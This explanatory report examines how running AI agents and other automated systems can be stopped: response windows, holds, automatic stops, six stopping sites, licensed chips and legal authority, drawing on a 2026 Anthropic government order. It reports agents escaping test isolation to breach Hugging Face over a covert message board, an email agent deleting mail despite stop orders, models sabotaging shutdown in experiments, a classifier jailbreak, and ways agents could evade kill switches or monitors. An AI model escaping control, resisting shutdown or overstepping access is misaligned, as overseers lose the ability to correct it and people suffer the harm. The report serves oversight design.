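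Each trade committed Knight to a price with another party. Knight could later sell the shares it had bought, but only at the market price, so selling them did not undo the purchase. Once the market had opened, nobody could have reacted fast enough to prevent the first trades, although the SEC found that monitoring the early emails could have prevented the whole episode. A quicker stop would still have greatly reduced the loss, which averaged about $10 million for each minute the router ran. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

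### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, stopped an attack by AI agents a week before OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, learned that the agents were its own. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than thirteen hours after first running code in one small part of the company's infrastructure, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

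METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined the agents' messages and reasoning with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, which they set up on 8 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face's defenders ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the remaining access, but it had already shrunk by then, and nobody has shown that any person caused it to shrink.

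Hugging Face did not know whose agents it had stopped. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, had reported it to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity inside its systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Its staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI learned from this that the two companies were probably investigating the same agents.

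The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers about 76 hours after they got onto the internet. OpenAI would have had to complete a stop within that time to prevent it, but the alert that led it to act came eleven and a half days after the agents got online, more than eight days too late. In the meantime, Hugging Face could protect its own servers but could not shut down the agents, and OpenAI, which could, did not know that it needed to. The stop that OpenAI began on 19 July could still limit further harm, and the replaced credentials were no longer usable, but the four repositories had already been extracted from Hugging Face.

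OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to the same kind of test and found that agents were using a shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the service failed on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, the day before the agents got online. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication, and it accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

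Confirming the shutdown took longer than ordering it. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the family of models involved was shut down, but they later found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

Most of what is known about OpenAI's detection and response in this timeline comes from OpenAI itself, because METR concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July and its agreed scope excluded how OpenAI investigated and what it planned to fix.

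The portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June, but the access wasn't discovered until August and notification followed in September. A stop in August could prevent further access but could not recover anything already copied in June. People whose details may be in the wrong hands also need to be notified, so that they know to change a password or watch their accounts for fraud.

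### Lengthening the window

If a company cannot make its staff respond faster, it may be able to give them more time with a hold, which delays the moment when an action becomes final so that people can cancel it. If the bank in the payments example settled after 40 minutes instead of 30, the engineer could wait for the director and still finish at minute 37, before any payment became final.

Holds work best when a financial or legal deadline would make the harm irreversible, because people set those deadlines. They can also protect information if they apply before its release, as when an email program waits a minute before sending each message. They are less useful against physical destruction, although an operator can sometimes delay the dangerous action, for example by making a machine wait before it opens a valve.

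A hold also delays legitimate actions. Suppliers may accept a payment that arrives 40 minutes later, but a brokerage that held every order for 40 minutes would lose customers. A company can limit the delays by holding only riskier actions, such as large payments, payments to new recipients and apparent duplicates. Harmful actions that look routine would then go through. For example, a thousand small payments to familiar suppliers could empty the account without being held.

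A hold is also of little use when nobody is watching. If the agent issues a wrong payment at two in the morning while the administrator is asleep, a 30-minute hold will end and the bank will send the money before anyone notices. The company could instead have unapproved payments expire. Legitimate payments issued overnight would then have to wait until morning, but the wrong ones would never leave the account. This would in effect make the agent the cautious kind that only proposes actions. The agent must also be unable to lift the hold, which it could do if its own credential let it mark payments as urgent.

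### Shortening the response

Automatic stops avoid the wait for human judgement and authorisation. The SEC mentions in a footnote that one trading group at Knight already had software that shut down certain strategies when their results went beyond a set limit. The order router had nothing similar. At its average rate of building up unwanted positions, it would have passed the account's $2 million limit in under a second. Knight might reasonably have wanted a much higher limit for the whole firm, to avoid halting normal business, but the router would have reached even $200 million in about a minute and a half.

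An automatic stop must cover actions the system has already started, because these can continue after the system itself has halted. Suppose software blocks the payment agent from issuing new payments at minute 6, when the alert comes, but the engineer still needs until minute 37 to cancel the pending ones. All 12 payments issued before the block will have settled by minute 36, so the automatic stop reduces the loss only from 14 payments to 12. If it also freezes pending payments, the company loses nothing, and its staff can take their time deciding which ones to release.

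Another approach is to keep people in charge but decide in advance what happens if they are unsure. OpenAI adopted such a rule after the Hugging Face incident. It is expanding a system that automatically monitors its agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitors flag something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the paged teams cannot conclusively show within a further 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

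OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond quickly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Until it has them, the rule depends on staff being awake and willing to follow it.

The rule changes what happens when responders are in doubt. On 27 June the staff had an explanation for the scanning, so they let the test continue. Under the new rule, an explanation would not have been enough, because the scanning was real. But the test was meant to measure hacking ability, so a responder might have expected the scanning and called the alert false. The rule would have helped only if OpenAI had ranked the alert as severe and its staff had called alerts false only when the reported activity had not happened.

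On 19 July, staff took more than five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the tests. A rule requiring a pause within 30 minutes would have had them start by 12:33, which could have prevented the agents from reading, at 14:43, 956 passwords, keys and other secrets that OpenAI had stored. But the responders would have needed to know what to pause. The alert concerned unusual use of internal accounts, and they connected it to the tests only later. OpenAI says it is developing tools to find and halt work across the company by type of task or agent, which would make such a rule much easier to follow.

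Thirty minutes is also too long for some systems. If the engineer in the payments example took the full 30 minutes to decide, she would finish at minute 42 even if she needed no permission, and the company would lose about 24 payments. This is worse than the original procedure, which included a 15-minute wait for the director. The time limit for judgement should be the time before the harm becomes irreversible, minus the time the other stages need. For the payment agent, that leaves the engineer less than 18 minutes. Outside authorities may be slower still, even when they hurry. The June 2026 order to Anthropic gave the company 90 minutes, according to a news headline that Perez cites.

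OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This would have left ample time for a 30-minute decision and a shutdown. METR did not test this claim in its investigation. Developers can also recognise the signs of an incident they have already studied more easily than those of a new one that begins differently. Even if the claim is right, an earlier page would not have been enough by itself, because OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the breach and decided that they did not need to stop anything.

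### How much warning agents give

Dhodapkar and Pishori tried to measure how far in advance a monitor could predict an agent's harmful act. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet carry out 40 simulated office and technical tasks several times each, for a total of 357 runs. After each step they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions were fully, partly or not at all reversible. They combined these into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". An agent reaches "violated" if, for example, it has read a confidential file and then irreversibly sends something over a network.

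Their model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next level depends only on the current one. They estimated from the runs how often agents moved between levels in a single step, and put the results in a table, P. The probability that an agent now at level i will commit a violation within h steps is then

[Pʰ]ᵢ,ᵥ

which is the entry in row i and the "violated" column after multiplying the table by itself h times. A monitor looks up this probability after each proposed action and steps in if it is too high. Because it remembers what the agent has already read, it can object to an email that would look harmless on its own.

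In 72 test runs, the monitor detected 36 of 38 violations (94.7 per cent) and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8 per cent). It gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. The percentages are uncertain because the samples are small. Dhodapkar and Pishori give 95 per cent confidence intervals of 83 to 99 per cent for detection and 5 to 27 per cent for false alarms.

The type of task may explain most of this success. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 system administration and debugging runs did. A rule that flagged every research, communication and data task at the start, regardless of what the agent then did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full set (97 per cent) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 per cent). The monitor does about as well as this rule, so its detection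 figures are weak evidence that it can tell a dangerous run from a safe one of the same type.

Some of the violations may also have been harmless. The labels record that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email said, so an agent that removed every private detail would still count as having leaked them. The tasks were simulations, and apart from 19 extra runs with a smaller Claude model, the results come from a single model.

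Dhodapkar and Pishori also use "point of no return" in a different sense, to mean a state from which the agent has more than an 85 per cent chance of committing a violation within five steps. In communication tasks, agents that reached the "elevated" risk level had a 96.9 per cent chance. But at that stage the agent has not yet sent anything, so a stop would still prevent the harm completely. Their threshold would be better described as the point at which waiting becomes too risky.

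The average warning of 3.7 steps is hard to compare with a deadline in minutes. If each step took ten seconds, a person would have 37 seconds, barely enough time to open a laptop. The monitor completes most checks in less than a microsecond, so software could respond in time. The software could also hold the agent's next action until someone had reviewed it. The agent would take no steps while it waited, so the person could deliberate for ten minutes without using up any of the warning.

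## Where a running AI system can be stopped

An AI agent usually runs on several machines owned by different companies, so anyone who wants to stop it has to choose where to act. Perez identifies six stopping sites, or places where someone can halt the agent: the model, the connections between the agent program and its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors inside them, and the power supply. He does not claim the list is complete, and it is not a sequence for switching things off. A halt at any one site leaves something running or unfinished elsewhere.

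### Halting an invoice agent

Suppose a forged letter has deceived the agent that pays a company's suppliers. By 10:00 a.m. the agent has replaced a supplier's bank details with the fraudster's and emailed the fraudster to confirm the change. It has submitted an £8,000 payment to the bank, and that payment will settle at 10:30. It has also scheduled 40 more payments in the company's online accounting service, which will send them to the bank at midnight. The model has just requested one further payment, which the agent program has not yet submitted.

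The company that provides the model can stop it from producing more output for this customer. The agent then can't plan anything new, but the program already has the last request and may still submit it to the bank.

The deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, normally controls the agent's connections to its tools. If the administrator revokes the program's bank credential in time, the program cannot submit the last payment. But the model is still running, and the program may try again or find another route. For example, an agent with access to email could ask someone in accounts to make the payment by hand. A deployer can make this harder by sending every tool request through a single gateway. Axios describes a commercial product, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials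 involved. MuleSoft claims that a halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but a gateway can only block requests that pass through it.

The deployer, or the cloud company it rents from, can shut down the server that runs the program, which ends the program's attempts to find another route. However, a person or an automatic recovery system can restart the program elsewhere, and if the list of unfinished tasks has survived, the new copy may still submit the payment. A halt can also merely postpone work in Anthropic's agent Cowork. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Cowork skips a scheduled task if the computer is asleep, then runs it automatically when the computer wakes.

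Shutting down the model's servers, which the model provider usually controls, has much the same effect on this agent as blocking the customer's account. The program keeps running and can still act on any request it has received. But every other customer loses the model too. A provider may have to accept this if it cannot tell which customers to block, as Anthropic could not when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals.

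The processors are the specialised chips that do the model's calculations. Perez lists the chip maker or a regulator as the usual controller, but neither can normally switch off a chip that someone else has bought. Export controls affect who can acquire chips but don't stop a chip that is already running.

The electricity company or the data centre can cut the power. This stops everything on the affected equipment, but it may corrupt the logs of what the agent did. The administrator would also need to know which building the program is running in, since cutting the power at the company's own office does not stop a program in a rented data centre. Axios points out that the strongest AI systems have no single plug to pull because they run across many computers.

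Some companies divide such work between several agents. One might read invoices, another approve them and a third submit payments, all using a shared task list. In a note, Perez adds the channel through which agents communicate as another place to stop the system. If the deployer closed the task list, the agents could not pass each other new work, but each would keep running and could finish the tasks it had already taken. Agents may also create channels that the deployer does not know about, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

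### Why halting does not clean up

None of these halts cancels the £8,000 payment or the midnight run, corrects the bank details, or recalls the email. Somebody has to ask the bank to cancel the payment before 10:30 and delete the scheduled run before midnight. Somebody also has to restore the supplier's real bank details, or a clerk who pays the next invoice by hand will send that money to the fraudster too.

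An opinion article in Gulf News warns that a problem can appear to be over on a dashboard while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. It advises businesses to check unfinished transactions and scheduled work before restarting an agent. These checks are especially important for the invoice agent, because a restarted copy would treat the false bank details as genuine.

Stopping the agent can also make the clean-up harder. If the staff use the same bank credential as the agent, revoking it locks them out too, and they may spend the half hour before settlement on hold with the bank. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular, quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, likes the idea of giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it. The company could then revoke the agent's access and keep its own. An administrator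 who cuts the power may also lose the record of which suppliers' details the agent changed. Disconnecting the agent's server from the network but leaving it switched on will often be better, as long as the agent cannot delete its own logs.

### The email agent that would not stop

A person can fail to reach an AI system's shutdown mechanism even when they own both the computer and the account involved. In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom Krebs on Security (2026) identifies as the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, asked an AI assistant called OpenClaw to go through her email inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. It began deleting messages in bulk.

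Willison reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. A minute later she told it not to do that, and by 6:03 she was ordering it to stop in capital letters. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that she could not get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host". This account comes from Yue herself, and her screenshots support it.

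Yue could see the deletions and needed nobody's permission to protect her own inbox, but her phone was connected to the agent only through a chat. A chat message is ordinarily more input for the model. The program may deliver it late, or the model may not follow it. When Yue ended the processes on her computer, she acted on the agent program directly.

She may have had a quicker option, because the agent was working on a Gmail account, and Gmail users can withdraw a program's access in their account settings, even from a phone. This would have been a halt at the tool connection, but she would have had to think of it while her inbox was emptying. Stopping the agent would not have restored the messages it had already deleted. At least one of its commands was meant to move messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she could probably have recovered those herself.

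### Keeping the stop outside the agent's control

Yue explained that her instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense the earlier conversation to fit the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The condensed version left out her instruction. This explanation does not involve an agent that wanted to escape control. Read-only access to the inbox would have been safer, because the email service enforces it and no change to the conversation can remove it.

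Instructing a model more firmly to allow shutdown is not a reliable alternative. Perez cites experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions meant to take priority over anything a user types. These tests were contrived and do not show how often deployed agents resist.

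Perez concludes that an agent should not be able to disable the mechanism that enforces a stop command or to judge whether a valid command binds it. In practice this depends largely on permissions. If a company installs a monitoring program on the same server as its agent, and the agent has administrator rights there, the agent can end the monitor as easily as any other program. It might do so just to free memory for its work. Revoking a credential also fails if the agent can issue itself another. The stop mechanism should therefore belong to an account, and preferably run on a machine, that the agent has no permission to change.

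The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework. Its other recommendations include:

- denying network access by default where possible, and permitting only the connections that a task requires;
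- separating the agent program, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model where possible;
- giving each agent its own identity, with short-lived credentials limited to its task;
- naming someone responsible for the agent's operation, and monitoring higher-risk activity as it happens;
- being able to halt the agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its communication with the model's infrastructure.

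The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

Cutting the network has an advantage over most of Perez's six halts because one firewall rule can disconnect the program from its tools, its model and other agents at once. The program keeps running but has nothing to act on, and its logs survive. The firewall must be out of the agent's reach, and the NCSC warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in such controls. For the invoice agent, the rule would prevent the last payment but not the midnight run, because the accounting service is outside the firewall.

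The technology news site DIGIT reports that the NCSC also describes four levels of network restriction. At the lowest level, an agent has unrestricted access. At the highest, it has no external connections and uses a model that the organisation hosts itself. The organisation could then halt the program or the model without asking another company. However, the agent could check invoices but not pay them, because payment would require a connection to the bank.

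### Stopping an agent that depends on several companies

Most deployers use a model that belongs to another company. A deployer can disconnect its own program from the model, but the model will keep serving other customers. The provider can cut off the deployer, but this may not stop the deployer's agent program. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that an agent that loses its connection to OpenAI can switch to Anthropic, then to a privately hosted model, and finally to a Chinese one.

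A developer may build in this kind of switch so that one provider's breakdown does not interrupt the work. The program needs an account with a second provider or its own copy of a model, and the replacement may do the job less well. Because an agent may be able to switch, a provider that cuts off a dangerous one can't assume it has stopped. The provider also can't see what the agent does next, so it should warn the deployer as well as block the account.

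Nguyen adds that an agent program may be only 20 or 30 lines long and can run anywhere on the internet, often across several computers, so the only guaranteed way to stop one is to shut down the whole internet. This is too pessimistic about an ordinary agent. A copy of the invoice program on an unknown server cannot pay anyone without a credential that the bank accepts, and the company can revoke that credential without finding the server. Nguyen's conclusion is more plausible for an agent that can steal new credentials, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

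Providers have even less control over a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. The provider can take down its download page, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. Each person who runs a copy can still stop it, but stopping every copy would require finding all of these people and persuading or compelling them to act.

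In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a list of research questions, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask how far AI could spread before an off switch for AI development became infeasible. One dangerous threshold they suggest is a model whose publication and spread would leave the world unable to implement an off switch, but they do not say where that threshold lies. Running a large model still requires many powerful processors, though, so some researchers have looked for a way to control those.

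### Processors that need permission to run

Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed operating licences for AI chips in a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. In a passage that Perez quotes, they describe a security module that ties the chip's functioning to a "periodically renewed license key". According to Axios, CNAS acknowledges that existing versions of this technology would need hardening against sophisticated attacks. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate to ensure they all had the mechanism.

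A licensed chip stops unless somebody renews its permission to run, so nobody has to send it a stop command, as they normally would with a running system. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that this design is necessary because an "off" signal can't reliably be sent to a chip that is in an unknown location, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

Software can work the same way, and Sherlock recommends credentials that expire after a set time. If the invoice agent's bank credential lasted an hour and only staff could renew it, the agent would stop making payments soon after everyone went home. If a program renewed it automatically, the expiry would not stop the payments unless someone could switch off the renewals.

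Petrie proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block performs some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right place. The block has a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip is switched on and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working. Renewing it takes three steps:

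1. The block generates a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret private key to produce a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the licence with a public key built into its circuits, and increases its allowance if the licence is genuine.

The public key can verify a licence but cannot create one, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret to steal. The nonce prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. Suppose a million chips each have 10,000 blocks, and every block uses two licences a day for five years. That makes about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. Since a nonce of 128 binary digits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, the probability that a new nonce matches any previous one is about

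(3.65 × 10¹³) / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵

The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, an AI chip.

The large number of blocks is meant to put the attacker at a disadvantage. Defenders of a computer system normally have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Here the attacker has to get round every block without damaging the chip, perhaps by disturbing its voltage or editing its circuits with a beam of ions. If each attempt succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the probability of getting past all 10,000 blocks would be

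0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. The attacker's chances would be much better if the chip could do useful work with some blocks still locked, and Petrie says at one point that an attacker would need to disable the majority. A flaw shared by all the blocks could also defeat them together. He therefore suggests using several different designs on each chip, including some that need no cryptography.

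### Objections to licensed chips

A licence is a slow way to stop a chip. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a network failure does not halt legitimate work. If the authoriser decides to stop a chip just after renewing a two-day licence, the chip can run for two more days. Because the licence limits operations rather than hours, the owner could make it last twenty days by running the chip at a tenth of full speed. A licence would be too slow to stop a payment that settles in half an hour, but it could interrupt someone who planned to use stolen chips for a year.

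The method is also indiscriminate, because a data centre may use the same processors for many customers, and refusing a licence would stop work for all of them. Petrie hopes later versions could license particular models or tasks, but his present design can license only the whole chip.

An off switch can also be misused. Whoever controls the private key can shut down every chip that depends on it, so a government could withhold licences from a company that had criticised it. A thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licences, and having 10,000 blocks would make no difference. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop permanently. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that human hackers, or an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could take over an off switch and use it to shut down other AI systems.

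Petrie's answers include requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the key, using different keys for different batches of chips, and storing backups in several places. Extra backups make a key harder to destroy but easier to steal. Requiring more approvals makes misuse harder but may also let one party halt legitimate work by refusing to cooperate. Petrie leaves open who should authorise chips, though he mentions national regulators and countries that have signed an agreement. Perez points out that the scheme's effectiveness depends on who decides about renewals and on what evidence.

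Renewal could also worry operators of data centres that keep their computers disconnected from outside networks for security. Petrie estimates that sending out the nonces requires about ten kilobytes of data, and acknowledges that operators may fear secrets could leak out with them.

Security blocks cannot be added to existing chips, which is their most serious limitation for the near future. Petrie presents a design but no working chip, and says new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace what is already in use. He cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips is doubling every ten months. If that rate continued and every new chip had security blocks from a certain date, older chips would provide half of the total computing power after ten months and an eighth after thirty. But the older chips would be as powerful as before, and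 anyone with enough of them could keep running the same models.

In earlier work, Petrie proposed putting the licence check in firmware, the basic software that operates a chip, and using the security hardware that chips already have. He considers this the quickest way to deploy an off switch backed by hardware. However, it may have a single point of failure that a sophisticated attacker could exploit, a weakness he hopes to remove by using thousands of separate blocks.

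### Last resorts

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping AI in a single building or data centre could be "trivially easy". Someone could pull a plug, cut the power or block internet access. If a dangerous agent had copied itself to computers that nobody could identify, governments might consider much broader measures. A global stop might even involve shutting down the internet, according to the newspaper. Vermeer also warned that anyone using a kill switch would probably need to act quickly and be fairly sure that it was necessary. He thinks this is harder for government staff than for the company operating the model.

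Jason Rebholz, co-founder of Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal off switch for AI was "near impossible" to implement today, and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. Even that shutdown would not guarantee that an AI system stopped, because an agent program with a copy of a model on the same computer could keep running without an internet connection and could still damage whatever was on its local network.

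An internet shutdown would also cut off many of the people trying to respond. Administrators could no longer log in to remote servers, and companies could not use online banking to cancel payments their agents had made. If the world's AI chips depended on licences renewed over the internet, chips doing useful work would also stop within days unless the authoriser could deliver renewals another way. Petrie suggests sending them by satellite or carrying them to data centres on storage devices.

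## Who may order a stop

Someone can be "able to stop" an AI system in four senses. She has the technical capacity if she can operate a stop mechanism. She has permission if the law and her employer's rules leave her free to use it. She has the power to order a stop if her instruction obliges somebody else to carry it out. She has a duty to stop the system if she would be at fault for letting it run.

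Permission and power are both forms of authority, but a person can have one without the other. In the company whose agent pays suppliers overnight, the finance director can't revoke the agent's credential because she doesn't know the bank password, but she has the power to order the administrator to do it. He already has the capacity to revoke it, but only her order gives him permission, and it also gives him a duty to do so. A thief who copied the credential would have the capacity but neither permission nor power. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued in 1913 that lawyers confused themselves by using the word "right" for both permissions and powers, and "able to stop" causes much the same confusion.

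### The operator in charge

One afternoon in August 2012, workers at Chevron's oil refinery in Richmond, California, found a leak in a corroded pipe. The unit was still running when the pipe ruptured later that day and the escaping vapour caught fire.

US federal rules assign the emergency shutdown of such a plant to "qualified operators". Perez explains that other employees have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. A worker who refuses gets out of danger, but the unit keeps running. After the fire, California adopted a rule for refineries that took effect in 2017. It requires employers to guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a safety hazard in the process, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

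The employee who sees the hazard still can't stop the unit, because shutting down a refinery in the wrong order can cause the release that everyone is trying to prevent. Under the rule, the employee can instead tell a particular person who is on shift, understands the process and needs nobody else's approval to stop it. A similar rule would have helped the night clerk who noticed the duplicate payments only if the company had also kept someone on duty with the credential and permission to revoke it.

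An operator with authority to order a shutdown is not required to order one. He may disagree with a well-founded recommendation to shut the system down, and under the rule the decision is his.

Public officials differ in whether they can order a stop themselves and whether they must. Under US federal workplace safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it. The federal environmental regulator can issue its own order under the Clean Air Act, for up to sixty days, when suing first is not practicable. In the European Union, member states must prohibit the operation of a major chemical site whose safety measures are seriously deficient. Legislators set these rules before any particular emergency. The US government had no such rules for AI when it decided in June 2026 that it wanted two models taken offline.

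### The June 2026 order

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Unlike Mythos, Fable ran behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

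Most of what is known about that Friday comes from unnamed people on both sides. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

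The caller set the 90-minute deadline in the phone call, several hours before the written order. Nobody has identified a law that gave the caller the power to set that deadline. At that point Anthropic was able to withdraw the models and was free to do so or refuse.

In the letter, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, claimed to change this by telling the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy seen by Bloomberg News. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

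Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of the people using its models, so it cut off everyone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that it asked Amazon's cloud division, which also offered the models, to revoke access for "all users in all regions". The government may have intended the nationality rule to stop access for everyone. A US official told Axios, for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline. According to the official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

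### What the two sides disagreed about

Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had seen evidence only of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests so that the safeguards do not block them. The technique essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would in effect halt all new releases by the leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

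The government took the jailbreak much more seriously. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

The published evidence on this technique favours Anthropic. The company later tested the one case in which Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model it tried could do the same, including a small and much weaker one of its own. Anthropic was testing its own product, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, also thought the government's response was far out of line with the findings. A group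 of cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same issue.

The government says it ran its own tests, but it has not published results that would settle the matter. Less than a day passed between Amazon's first call and the letter, which left little time for thorough testing.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they worked with several agencies for almost three weeks. The US official who spoke to Axios said the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, replied that Anthropic's changes were not good enough, and the company made more.

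The Commerce Department first relaxed the order for Mythos alone. A letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable available again worldwide the next day. Mythos returned to a set of American organisations, while the company kept negotiating about its other partners.

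In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that in return it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards before release, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

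Lutnick's June letter had set no test for the models' return, so Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy the agencies. Aviation regulators handled the conditions for return better when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its order within days of a second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause, but lifted it only after publishing the repairs that every aircraft needed before it could fly again.

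### Whether the order was lawful

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often sent such letters to semiconductor makers about particular Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

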